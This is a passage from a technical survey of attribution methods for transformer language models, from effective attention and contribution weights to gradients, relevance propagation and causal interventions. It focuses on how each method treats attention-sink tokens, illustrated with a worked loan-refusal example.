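$$A = A^{\parallel} + A^{\perp}, \qquad A^{\parallel}T = 0$$

where each row of $A^{\parallel}$ lies in the null space of *T*, the set of weightings that the value vectors cancel completely. Brunner and colleagues call the remaining part, $A^{\perp}$, effective attention. In BERT, whose heads have 64 dimensions, effective attention equals ordinary attention for texts of fewer than 64 tokens and diverges from it as texts get longer. On the Wikipedia segments, the peak of attention to the separator in the middle layers disappeared.

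Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, tested this more broadly by training BERT on five language tasks. They sorted the attention maps by visual pattern. Vertical stripes, which usually mark attention to delimiter tokens, made up 27.9% of raw attention maps but 11.5% of effective attention maps on one task, and 35.5% and 13.6% on another. In the last layer, effective attention from the classification token gave much less weight to separators and punctuation on most tasks, and more to nouns, verbs and pronouns. It did not reduce attention to the classification token itself, contrary to what Brunner and colleagues had suggested.

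Kobayashi and colleagues' norm-based analysis found a small contribution from the classification token. This need not conflict with Sun and Marasović's result, because they used models trained to give their answer at that token, while Kobayashi and colleagues used BERT before any such training. Sun and Marasović suggested formally comparing the two methods, partly because norm-based analysis avoids a computationally intensive matrix decomposition for each of BERT's 144 heads.

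The loan example exposes a deeper problem with effective attention. The value vectors there have one dimension, with entries 0, 1 and 4, so the effective attention from position B is

$$\frac{0.35}{0^2+1^2+4^2}\,(0,\ 1,\ 4) \approx (0,\ 0.02,\ 0.08)$$

The sink is gone, but "defaulted" now gets 80% of the total instead of 57%. A head that gave D 65% of its attention, "renting" 35% and "defaulted" almost none would also output 0.35 and have the same effective attention, so "defaulted" would still get 80%. Effective attention is the smallest set of weights that would produce the output, which may differ from the weights the head actually used.

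This example is extreme because real value vectors have many dimensions. But the null space grows with the length of the text, and for 1,000 tokens and 64 dimensions it has at least 936 dimensions. Short texts have the opposite problem because effective attention removes only what has exactly no effect. In a 40-token application, a sink with a very short value vector would normally keep its full 80%.

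Effective attention can also include negative weights, and its rows may not sum to one. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a version called efficient attention, whose rows do sum to one. In the loan example, a projection with that constraint makes D a sink again, with weights of 0.59 on D, 0.43 on "renting" and −0.02 on "defaulted".

### Contribution weights

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, keep the head's actual weights and add the direction that norm-based analysis ignores. With $o_i$ now standing for the output after the mapping by *W*, the contribution weight of token *j* is

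$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i\cdot\alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2} = \alpha_{ij}\;\frac{\lVert\tilde v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\;\cos(o_i,\tilde v_j)$$

The three factors are the attention weight, the length of the token's vector relative to the output's, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A token's score is positive if its vector points partly in the output's direction, negative if it points partly in the opposite direction, and zero if it is at right angles to the output. The scores sum to one. For a layer with several heads, the scores are computed against the combined output of all the heads, so they sum to one over heads and tokens together.

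In the loan example, the contribution weights are 0, 0.43 and 0.57. For the application with "employed", they are −3 and 4. The signs are right, but dividing by a small output inflates the sizes, as it does whenever contributions nearly cancel. Heads that output almost nothing are common where there are sinks. Dividing by the combined output of all heads is safer, unless the heads' outputs also cancel each other.

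To test the measure, Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked tokens by their average score over all later positions. They then set the transformed value vectors of the top-ranked or bottom-ranked tokens to zero in each layer and measured how much worse the model predicted text. They tested four causal models (Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B) on mathematics problems of up to 512 tokens, then repeated the tests on educational web pages. Contribution weights were best at identifying both important and unimportant tokens. Raw attention weights were generally worst. Multiplying them by vector lengths helped, but adding direction gave the largest improvement.

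These tests have two limitations for an audit. The ranking used the absolute value of each score, so the tests didn't check whether the signs were right. The tests also removed value vectors inside each layer, where the vector at a position may already hold content from other words, so a good ranking of the vectors is not necessarily a good ranking of the words in an application.

The researchers then examined which factors determine a token's contribution in Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how much of the variance in contribution weights each combination of factors explains.

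| Factors included | First token | Other tokens | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 7.9% | 44.9% | 5.5% |
| Attention weight × relative length | 15.7% | 57.9% | 48.9% |
| Attention weight × direction | 61.1% | 83.4% | 30.5% |
| Relative length × direction | 72.5% | 2.1% | 2.0% |

All three factors together would explain 100% by definition, so these figures describe how the factors vary and are not further evidence of faithfulness. The attention weight is a nearly useless guide to the first token's contribution. It is a moderate guide for other tokens, and a much better one when combined with direction. With all tokens pooled, adding length to the weight helps more than adding direction, probably because the biggest single error is a huge weight on a very short vector. An auditor who only wants to stop sinks from dominating a map can therefore rely mostly on lengths, but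 also needs directions to rank the remaining words.

On average, the first token in Llama 3.1 8B received 70.8% of the attention but had a contribution weight of 14.2%. The paper reports the same figures for the 3B model, which may be a copying error. In the 1B model, the contribution weight was 24.3%.

### When the tests include sinks

In their main removal tests, Cunningham and Muça Cirone kept the sinks, which they identified as tokens whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with that of the beginning-of-sequence token. They argued that deleting sinks would disproportionately damage the attention-based rankings and obscure the comparison of meaningful tokens.

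In an appendix, the researchers report what happens without this protection. Attention weights rank the sinks first, so the first deletions remove them and the model collapses immediately. Contribution weights rank sinks lower, and the model degrades more smoothly. When the researchers deleted the lowest-ranked tokens instead, Qwen3-8B deteriorated early, because it depends on its several sinks and most of the measures rated them as unimportant.

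The paper treats the collapse as a failure of attention weights, on the grounds that they rank structural tokens as important when they are not. But a ranking does well in an ordinary removal test if deleting its top tokens does great damage, and by that standard the sinks belonged first. The two judgments use different meanings of "important", because a token without content can still affect the computation. Contribution weights are better suited to finding the words that supplied content, but a low contribution weight does not show that a token is dispensable.

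### Sinks as suppressors

Cunningham and Muça Cirone scaled down the value vector of the first token, the sink, towards zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, on 128 texts of 1,024 tokens. The model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose steadily as the vector shrank. If the vector were merely close to zero, shortening it further should have done little harm. They concluded that the sink actively suppresses information, and the plain-language summary of *Contribution Weights* compares it to a "stabilizing brake".

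Their explanation is based on the directions of the value vectors. Those of ordinary tokens point slightly the same way, with an average cosine of about 0.2 between them, while the first token's has a cosine of about −0.2 with theirs. A head with no relevant information to gather still gives many tokens a small weight, and because their value vectors partly align, these small contributions add up. The value vector of the first token, which is the attention sink, points partly the other way and cancels some of the sum.

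This changes how the output should depend on the sink's share of attention, $\alpha$. Let $\kappa$ be the length of the attention-weighted average of the other tokens' vectors, and $\gamma$ the dot product of that average with the sink's vector $\tilde v_1$. Then

$$\lVert o_i\rVert^2 \approx \alpha^2\lVert\tilde v_1\rVert^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\gamma + (1-\alpha)^2\kappa^2$$

Suppose the sink's vector has length 0.2, the others have length 1, the cosines are as above, and the head spreads its remaining attention evenly over many tokens. Then $\kappa^2$ is about 0.2 and $\gamma$ is −0.04. The output is shortest, at 0.14, when the sink gets 75% of the attention. At 100% it rises to 0.20, because the other tokens' vectors no longer partly cancel the sink's. The researchers found the same pattern in a real head, where the output was shortest when the sink got well below 100% of the attention.

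The evidence suggests suppression but isn't conclusive. Shrinking a value vector reduces everything it contributes, so perplexity would also rise if the sink supplied a useful constant and the opposing direction were incidental. The first position attends only to itself, so shrinking its value vector also changes what that position receives, which could disturb the sink in later layers. Suppression by the value vector can't be essential to all models, because the small models that Gu and colleagues trained with a sink value fixed at zero predicted text just as well as ordinary ones.

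Even so, the experiment rules out the simplest reading of norm-based analysis, that a token with a short value vector can be ignored. A negative contribution from the beginning-of-sequence token is still not evidence in the applicant's favour, because that token is the same in every application.

### Adding the rest of the layer

A score for the head's output leaves out the vector that the residual connection carries past the layer. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended norm-based analysis to include this vector and the layer normalisation that follows. Normalisation subtracts a vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and rescales each entry. These steps can be applied to each token's part separately, using the standard deviation of the full vector, and the results add up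 to the exact output, apart from a constant.

They used this to measure how much of a position's new vector comes from other positions rather than from its own previous content.

| What the analysis includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Attention weights and value vectors | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights and a fixed half for the residual connection | 48.6% | 47.9% |
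| Attention weights, value vectors and actual residual vectors | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| All of these and normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

The third row shows the assumption behind attention rollout. It overstates the mixing by a factor of more than two in these models, partly because heads put so much of their attention on short vectors. The values behind the average range from 1.3% to 61.3% in BERT-base.

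Two methods from 2022 use measures like these in rollout instead of raw attention weights. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) added the second normalisation, at the end of each BERT layer. On film-review sentences, the rank correlation with a gradient-based score was −0.24 for standard rollout, 0.44 with value vectors, and 0.73 with the actual residual vectors as well. Adding the first normalisation reduced it to −0.21, and adding the second raised it to 0.77. The second normalisation probably undoes much of what the first does, so including only the first can give a worse attribution than omitting both.

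The other method is ALTI, which Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, proposed because lengths ignore direction and a few very large coordinates can dominate them. ALTI scores a token by how close its part, $T_{ij}$, lies to the whole output $y_i$ of the attention block:

$$\text{score}_{ij} \propto \max\bigl(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_{ij}\rVert_1\bigr)$$

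ALTI measures distance as a sum of absolute differences, which gives extreme coordinates less influence than squaring would. In BERT, deleting the words that ALTI ranked highest in film-review sentences lowered the predicted label's probability by an average of 0.317, compared with 0.174 for GlobEnc and 0.074 for standard rollout. However, ALTI sets negative scores to zero, so a word that counted against the refusal would get the same score as one that had no effect.

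Neither method accounts for how the feed-forward network changes each token's contribution. The network processes each position separately, but the vector it receives already contains parts from several words, and the network can amplify one part and shrink another. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, found that this happens in BERT-type models and in two small causal models, GPT-2 and OPT. The networks tended to strengthen links between pieces of one word or between words of a fixed expression. The residual connection and normalisation around the network then weakened these effects, and an auditor who measures only the attention block misses both changes.

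### From a layer's output to the decision

All these scores measure a token's share of some layer's output, but later layers may use only part of that output. Suppose the value vectors in the loan example have a second direction, unrelated to refusal, along which "renting" has a value of 6 and "defaulted" has 0. The head's output is now 0.35 towards refusal and 0.90 along the second direction. Norm-based analysis gives "renting" 82%, ALTI's formula gives it 84%, and its contribution weight is 92%. But if the rest of the model uses only the refusal direction, "defaulted" contributed more to the decision than "renting" did (0.20 compared with 0.15).

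Rollout cannot correct this afterwards because it reduces each token's vector to a single number before moving to the next layer. It passes on 82% for "renting" even if the next layer discards most of what "renting" added. *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) avoids this loss by keeping the vectors. It splits the vector at each position into a sum with one part for each input token, and carries the parts through every layer and the final classifier. Each token then gets a signed score for each possible label, and the scores for a label sum to the model's own score for it.

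The difficult step is the feed-forward network, whose activation function *g* does not split into a sum. If the parts $s_k$ reaching one unit add up to *s*, DecompX divides the unit's output in proportion:

$$g(s) = \sum_k \frac{g(s)}{s}\,s_k$$

The 2023 analysis of feed-forward blocks instead averages gradients on the way from zero to *s*, but for a single unit with $g(0)=0$ this gives the same split. The parts always sum to the unit's output, but the split can understate a decisive word's effect. Suppose "renting" adds 3 to a unit's input and "defaulted" subtracts 7. With BERT's activation function, the unit's output is then almost zero, so both words get almost no credit. Without "defaulted", the output would have been about 3.

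On film-review sentences, masking the top-ranked words lowered the predicted label's probability by 0.627 for DecompX, 0.416 for ALTI and 0.307 for GlobEnc, averaged over different amounts of masking. DecompX did worse without the classifier than without the feed-forward networks. Modarressi and colleagues found that separators got disproportionately high scores unless the model's learned constants were divided among the tokens. They never masked the special tokens, so their masking tests could not check this correction. They tested only BERT and RoBERTa, so the results don't show how DecompX handles a first-token sink in a causal model.

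Even this full decomposition treats the attention weights as fixed, so its scores reflect the content a token passes on but not the token's effect on how much attention other tokens receive. In the loan example, D scores zero with every method that multiplies weights by value vectors, although the output would be five times as large without D. Value zeroing, from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), instead measures how much the output changes when a token's value vector is set to zero and the attention weights stay the same. D's value vector is already zero, so its score would still be zero.

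## Gradient and relevance-propagation attributions

Attributions built from value vectors hold the attention weights fixed, so they miss how the beginning-of-sequence token D in the loan example lowers the weights on both words. Gradients can capture this effect. A gradient measures how the output responds to a small change in a quantity the auditor chooses, which can be an attention weight, the score behind that weight, or the token's input vector. This choice can determine whether a sink receives no attribution or most of it.

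### Plain gradients and input times gradient

Let *F* be the number to explain, such as the model's raw score for refusal, and let $x_j$ be the input vector of token *j*. The plain gradient scores the token by

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j} \right\rVert$$

It holds the other tokens' input vectors fixed and lets everything inside the model respond, including the attention weights.

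A sink enters this score through its attention weight. Write $s_{ij}$ for the score that the softmax turns into $\alpha_{ij}$, and $g_i$ for the gradient of *F* with respect to the head's output $o_i$. If $x_j$ is the vector that enters the layer at another position *j*, and $W_V$ is the value matrix, the effect that passes through one head to position *i* is

$$\alpha_{ij}\left[\,W_V\, g_i + g_i\cdot(v_j - o_i)\,\frac{\partial s_{ij}}{\partial x_j}\right]$$

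The first term is the effect through the value vector, and the second is the effect through the score. In the loan example, if each value rises one for one with its token's input, the first term gives 0.80 for D, 0.15 for "renting" and 0.05 for "defaulted", the same numbers as the attention row. D ranks first even though its value is zero, because the gradient measures how much the output would change if that value changed.

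Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020), in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, found this close match in practice. Using 1,800 short texts, they computed the gradients of each head's output with respect to the vectors entering that head. In 90% of BERT's heads, the correlation between these gradients and the attention weights was above 0.85. When they traced the gradients back to the input words instead, the correlation fell with depth, and its median in the last four layers was below 0.25.

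In heads that attended mostly to the separator, the gradients spread over the whole text. Pascual and colleagues concluded that the separator stores general context, which is hard to reconcile with Clark and colleagues' finding that separators attend mostly to each other. The gradient evidence is weaker than it looks because Pascual and colleagues rescaled each head's scores to sum to one, which gives a head that adds almost nothing as full a map as any other. A short value vector can also have a large derivative.

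Multiplying the gradient by the input gives a signed score:

$$x_j\cdot\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j}$$

Input times gradient approximates the model as linear around the current input and estimates how much the output would fall if a token's vector shrank to zero. Counting only the gradient through the values, the loan example gives 0, 0.15 and 0.20, the same products as in the previous section. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that researchers who study models' internal parts rediscovered this method and named it attribution patching.

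Both methods can be noisy. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) describes plain gradient maps as often too noisy to pick out the relevant inputs. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) attributes the noise to gradient shattering, where a deep network's gradients fluctuate sharply between nearly identical inputs. SmoothGrad, one of the methods compared in *GrAInS* (2025), averages the gradients over several copies of the input with random noise added. This smooths out fluctuations, but a sink that draws heavy attention in every copy would keep its high score.

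Layer normalisation causes a different problem because it divides a vector by a measure of its size. Doubling the vector therefore leaves the result almost unchanged. When scaling a function's input doesn't change its output, the input times the gradient sums to zero. Most of the attribution is therefore lost at each such layer, however much information the layer passes on. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies attention heads and layer normalisation as the main reasons gradient explanations of Transformers are unreliable.

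### Weight gradients and score gradients

An auditor can also differentiate with respect to a quantity inside the head. For the attention weight and the score behind it, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = g_i\cdot v_j, \qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial s_{ij}} = \alpha_{ij}\; g_i\cdot(v_j - o_i)$$

The second formula follows from the softmax. Raising one token's score increases its weight and lowers the other weights by the same total amount, in proportion to their size. The effect on the head's output therefore depends on how the token's value compares with the average that the head already outputs. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) uses this expression to trace a prediction back through queries and keys.

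| Loan example, position B | D | "renting" | "defaulted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Gradient with respect to the weight | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Gradient with respect to the score | −0.28 | 0.0975 | 0.1825 |

The sink, D, has a weight gradient of zero, but its score gradient is the largest in magnitude. The score gradients in a row sum to zero, so when both words push towards refusal, D's gradient has to offset both of theirs. When the words disagree, D's gradient need not be the largest. With "employed" (a value of −1) in place of "renting", the score gradients are −0.04 for D, −0.1575 for "employed" and 0.1975 for the other word.

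The weight gradient for D describes the effect of raising D's weight from 0.80 to 0.81 while the words' weights stay at 0.15 and 0.05. The model cannot make this change, because attention weights must sum to 1 and these sum to 1.01. In the real head, the extra 0.01 has to come from the words. If it comes from them in proportion to their weights, the output falls by 0.0175. Only differences between weight gradients describe possible changes. For example, moving 0.01 of the attention from D to "defaulted" raises the output by 0.04.

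Clark and colleagues found near-zero gradients on the attention weights to BERT's separators. A near-zero gradient on a sink's weight shows that the sink's value vector adds little in the direction that matters to the output. The model can still depend heavily on the sink, as Barbero and colleagues showed by removing the beginning-of-sequence token.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

The score gradient does reflect the sink, but only for small changes, and it becomes less informative as the sink gets stronger. The table varies D's share while keeping the loan example's values and the 3:1 ratio between the two words' weights.

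| Attention on D | Output | Gradient with respect to D's score | Change in output if D is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.875 | −0.438 | +0.875 |
| 80% | 0.350 | −0.280 | +1.400 |
| 95% | 0.088 | −0.083 | +1.663 |
| 99% | 0.018 | −0.017 | +1.733 |

When D receives 99% of the attention, removing it would make the output 100 times as large, yet the gradient is close to zero because a small change in D's score barely changes the weights. This problem, called saturation, affects gradients wherever a function has flattened out.

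Integrated gradients address this by averaging gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, meant to represent the absence of information, to the actual input:

$$\text{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j}\bigl(x' + t(x-x')\bigr)\,dt$$

The scores of all tokens sum to $F(x) - F(x')$. In practice, software adds up a limited number of steps. Huang and Chan (2026) used 16 steps in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. With a single step at the actual input and a baseline of zero, the method reduces to input times gradient.

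If an auditor integrated the gradient over D's score alone, starting from a baseline so low that D got almost no attention, the result would be about −1.40 when D has 80% of the attention and −1.73 when it has 99%. The integral captures the full effect, which the local gradient misses.

The result of integrated gradients depends on the baseline, and text generators have no natural one. *Noiser* (2025) runs the method on language models with a baseline of all zeros. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that models trained to predict the next token never learn to treat zero vectors or padding tokens as missing information. The model in that paper is trained to fill in masked tokens, so its mask token is a more meaningful baseline.

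The baseline also determines whether a sink can receive any score. If the baseline keeps the beginning-of-sequence token unchanged, then $x_j - x'_j$ is zero for that token and so is its attribution. If the baseline erases the token, the path runs through inputs with a damaged or missing sink, and the scores of the ordinary words come partly from a malfunctioning model. An auditor who wants to rank the words of an application should therefore keep the fixed tokens in the baseline, but has to change the sink token to find out whether the decision depends on it.

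### Attention times gradient

Chefer, Gur and Wolf, in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, combine the weight gradient with the attention weight. In each layer, they multiply the two, set negative products to zero and average over the heads:

$$\bar A = \operatorname{mean}_h\left[\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial A^{(h)}}\odot A^{(h)}\right)^{+}\right], \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar A\,R$$

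Here $A^{(h)}$ is the attention matrix of head *h*, and *R* starts as the identity matrix and accumulates the scores layer by layer. The method resembles attention rollout but uses gradients to weight each connection. Each layer's matrix holds the value vectors fixed, and the feed-forward networks affect the scores only through the gradients.

Before clipping, each entry is $\alpha_{ij}\, g_i\cdot v_j$, the attention-weighted value vector measured along the direction that affects the output. This solves the problem from the end of the previous section, where "renting" had a large value along a direction that the rest of the model ignored. The gradient $g_i$ is zero along that direction, so the products stay at 0.15 for "renting" and 0.20 for "defaulted". D's product is 0.80 × 0 = 0, so its connection does not shift the scores towards the first token, whereas in rollout it does.

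The method suppresses a sink only if its value vector contributes almost nothing along $g_i$. If D had a value of 0.5 instead of 0, its product would be 0.40 and it would rank first in every application. The ranking can also differ between two models that compute the same function. For example, a version of the loan model could add 2 to every value and subtract 2 from the head's output. The output would still be 0.35 because the weights sum to one, but the products would become 1.60 for D, 0.45 for "renting" and 0.30 for "defaulted". D would rank first again, and "renting" would overtake "defaulted". The score gradients would not change, because they depend on the difference between each value and the average. The example is plausible because BERT adds a learned constant to its value vectors.

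Grad-SAM, which Barkan, Hauon and colleagues (2021) developed for BERT, skips the multiplication across layers and averages the clipped products over all layers, heads and positions:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{LMN}\sum_{l,m,j} \left[A^{lm}\odot \operatorname{ReLU}\!\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial A^{lm}}\right)\right]_{ij}$$

*L* is the number of layers, *M* the number of heads per layer and *N* the number of tokens. Barkan and colleagues set the scores of the classification, separator and padding tokens to minus infinity because they reasoned that these tokens cannot provide good explanations. Their good results on ordinary words therefore don't show whether multiplying by the gradient suppresses attention sinks.

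Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's variant for text generators, replaces the softmax weights with the query-key scores, rescaled so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. This prevents one token from taking nearly all the weight, but it gives the lowest-scoring token a weight of 0 whatever its value vector contains. In the loan example, the rescaled scores are 1 for D, 0.40 for "renting" and 0 for "defaulted". Multiplied by the values, they give 0, 0.40 and 0, so the most damaging word gets no attribution, just like the sink. In a long text, the rescaling sets only the lowest-scoring token in each head to 0, though other low-scoring tokens also lose much of their weight.

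### What clipping removes

Barkan and colleagues clip negative gradients because BERT produces many tiny attention weights with negative gradients, and the products of these weights and gradients can add up to cancel the few large positive products. To test clipping, they kept only the top-ranked 30% of the tokens in film reviews and masked the rest. The model's F1 score was 0.949 with clipping and 0.743 without. On shorter film-review sentences, with 20% of the tokens kept, the difference was much smaller (0.823 compared with 0.810).

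Clipping negative products to zero removes evidence against the prediction. Achtibat and colleagues object that Chefer and colleagues' method can only attribute positively. In the example, clipping raises the product for "employed" from −0.15 to 0, so the word that helped the applicant looks exactly like a no-op token.

Clipping before averaging can reverse a word's apparent effect. If "employed" has a product of 0.2 in one head and −0.3 in another, the average is −0.05, but the average of the clipped products is 0.1, so the map would show the word as a reason for refusal. Clipping also hides any sink whose value vector opposes the output, such as the suppressing sink that Cunningham and Muça Cirone described.

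An auditor can avoid the cancellation and keep the signs by summing positive and negative products separately. The totals for "employed" would then be 0.2 and −0.3, and a reader could see that the heads disagree.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and passes it backwards through the network. Each layer divides the relevance it receives among its inputs, and the aim is conservation, which means that the total stays the same from layer to layer. For a linear layer, the basic rule divides relevance in proportion to what each input contributed:

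$$R_k = \sum_m \frac{x_k W_{km}}{z_m + \epsilon}\,R_m$$

Here $x_k W_{km}$ is what input *k* adds to unit *m*, $z_m$ is that unit's total, and the small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. An activation function passes all its relevance to its single input. LRP treats the divisor in normalisation as a constant, which avoids the loss of credit that affects input times gradient.

Attention is the difficult part because the head multiplies attention weights by value vectors, and both depend on the input. CP-LRP, the approach in *XAI for Transformers*, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the value vectors. In the loan example, this again gives 0, 0.15 and 0.20, which sum to the output of 0.35.

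AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, sends half of the relevance through the values and half through the weights. With a single output direction and $\epsilon$ left out, the rules are

$$R(v_j) = R(\alpha_{ij}) = \frac{\alpha_{ij}v_j}{2\,o_i}\,R(o_i), \qquad R(s_{ij}) = s_{ij}\Bigl(R(\alpha_{ij}) - \alpha_{ij}\sum_l R(\alpha_{il})\Bigr)$$

The relevance of each score then splits evenly between the query and the key. In the loan example, the bracketed term in the second rule is half the score gradient, so the sink reappears in the attribution. The result also depends on the scores, which the example has not yet specified. Scores of 2.77, 1.10 and 0 produce the example's attention weights, and the rules then give the following results.

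| AttnLRP relevance at position B | D | "renting" | "defaulted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the values | 0 | 0.075 | 0.10 |
| Through the keys | −0.19 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Through the query | 0 | 0 | −0.17 |
| Total | −0.19 | 0.10 | −0.07 |

"Defaulted" has a negative total because it is at the attending position. It receives the query's relevance, which is negative mainly because the query directs most of the attention to the sink. Scores of 0, −1.67 and −2.77 would produce the same weights and output, but totals of 0, 0.03 and −0.19. An auditor who knew only the attention weights and value vectors could not predict either result.

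The totals also fall far short of 0.35. Achtibat and colleagues accept some loss at the softmax because it gives every token a positive weight even when all scores are zero. They assign that default behaviour to a bias term, which absorbs relevance. The loan example exaggerates the loss and leaves out the residual connection, which would add relevance to "defaulted". Jantsch and colleagues used a similar softmax rule on a real model and measured a loss of about 2.3% per layer on 200 factual prompts. At the input, the total of their scores differed from the model's output by 0.73 on a normalised scale, compared with 1.01 for input times gradient and 6.59 for plain gradients.

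You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, argue that AttnLRP's softmax rule makes attributions worse overall. If a head attends evenly to all tokens by default, the rule still assigns relevance to them, although removing any one of them might change nothing. If the attention scores are large but similar, the gradient is nearly uninformative even though removing a token could have a large effect. They found that CP-LRP's scores matched the effect of removing words better than AttnLRP's on one of two film-review datasets and about equally well on the other. Achtibat and colleagues had found AttnLRP ahead in their own tests.

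When You et al. switched off the softmax rule one layer at a time in BERT, the gains were largest in the middle and later layers. These overlap with the layers where BERT attends most to its separator tokens, so attention sinks may be part of the reason. You et al. didn't test this, and they point instead to several layers in that range where attention is spread more evenly.

AttnLRP's rule for products can provably give different relevance scores for the same function, depending on the order of multiplication. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, a network that first multiplies 2 by 3 assigns relevance of 6, 6 and 12 to the three numbers, while one that first multiplies 3 by 4 assigns 12, 6 and 6. In two small image classifiers that computed identical outputs in a different order, the correlation between the AttnLRP scores was only 0.79. Integrated gradients were identical for both classifiers but were not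 faithful, since their correlation with the effect of removing pixels was −0.37.

The half-and-half split is also a choice. Jantsch and colleagues give half of a head's relevance to the values and a quarter each to queries and keys, then vary this balance and the corresponding one in the feed-forward networks. Token rankings worked best with 50% to 70% of the weight on the routes that carry content, while rankings of internal components worked best with about 20%. If an audit's conclusion about a word changes with this setting, the auditor should report that.

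### Relevance that belongs to a position

A high score on the first word may reflect its position more than its meaning. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, point out that earlier LRP methods for Transformers assign no relevance to position. In models such as GPT-2, the input at each position is the sum of a word vector $E_i$ and a position vector $P_i$. Bakish and colleagues divide the relevance between them in proportion to their size in each coordinate:

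$$R(P_i) = \frac{P_i}{P_i + E_i + \epsilon}\,R(P_i + E_i)$$

If the position contributes 3 and the word contributes 1 to a coordinate with relevance 0.4, the position gets 0.3 and the word gets 0.1. A method that reports only the word's share omits three quarters of the relevance.

Many newer models have no position vector and instead rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. For these models, Bakish and colleagues assign half the relevance of each position's query and half the relevance of its key to the rotation at that position, in every layer. This works only if relevance reaches the queries and keys, so it cannot be combined with CP-LRP's treatment of attention.

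Their final score adds the positive part of the word's relevance to the positive part of the position's relevance. This may suit a task that depends on word order, but it can mislead an auditor looking at a sink. Ran-Milo and colleagues showed that the first-token sink in GPT-2 comes almost entirely from the position vector. A combined score would assign the sink's relevance to whatever word comes first, such as the applicant's name. An auditor can avoid this by reporting word relevance and position relevance separately.

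### Attribution to special tokens

Few studies have measured how much attribution these methods give to special tokens, partly because researchers often exclude such tokens before ranking the rest. In *ADAG*, for example, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the activity of individual feed-forward neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct back to the input tokens, but ignored attribution to the beginning-of-sequence token in all their experiments.

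Their method treats attention weights as constants and blocks gradients through queries and keys, so it cannot show how the sink affects other tokens' weights. The beginning-of-sequence token could still receive a score through its value vectors if they are short but not zero.

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) leaves out punctuation and formatting markers to reduce noise. In a chat model, these markers include the chat template, which separates the user's turns from the model's. An auditor who leaves out these tokens should first record how much of the attribution they received, because two words with 60% and 40% of the remaining score might together account for only a tenth of the total.

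Excluding punctuation is safer with gradient and relevance-propagation attributions than with an attention heatmap, where it can remove evidence that the model stored at a full stop. A gradient with respect to the input traces that evidence back through the full stop to the word "defaulted", which keeps its score when the auditor drops the full stop's score. CP-LRP and AttnLRP trace the same path.

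The exclusion should cover only markers with no content of their own. A lender's instructions at the start of the prompt are also identical for every applicant, but a line such as "refuse anyone who rents" could decide the case.

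## Causal interventions on sink tokens

A causal intervention makes a change, reruns the model and measures the effect on the output, whereas a gradient predicts the effect of a small change without making it. There are several ways to remove a token from the computation, and they can give opposite results for a sink token.

### Five interventions

The simplest intervention is to delete the token from the text, which requires only black-box access. This shows whether the model would have decided differently without that word. But deletion changes several things at once, because later tokens move up one position and the model recomputes every vector that drew on the deleted token. Deleting the first token may also move the sink to another token. In the loan example, if "renting" moved into first place and took on D's score and value of zero, the output would fall from 0.35 to 0.24. If no token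 replaced D as the sink, the output would rise to 1.75.

An auditor can instead leave the token in place and block attention to it, by setting its score to minus infinity before the softmax. This tests whether the attending position depends on its direct connection to the token. Blocking D at position B multiplies the other two weights by five, to 0.75 and 0.25, and raises the output from 0.35 to 1.75. For any token *j*, blocking changes the head's output by

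$$\Delta_{\text{block}} = \frac{\alpha_{ij}\,(o_i - v_j)}{1-\alpha_{ij}}$$

The effect of blocking a token is the negative of the gradient with respect to the token's score, divided by $1-\alpha_{ij}$. In magnitude, the effect and the gradient are almost equal for a token that receives little attention, but for D the effect is five times as large.

Setting a token's value vector to zero tests whether the attending position uses the information in that vector, without changing any attention weights. D's value vector is already zero, so the output stays at 0.35.

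| Change in the output at B | D | "renting" | "defaulted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block attention before the softmax | +1.40 | −0.115 | −0.192 |
| Set the value to zero | 0 | −0.15 | −0.20 |

The sink token D looks decisive when the auditor blocks attention to it, but irrelevant when the auditor zeroes its value vector. This is because D affects how much attention weight the other tokens receive but passes on no content of its own.

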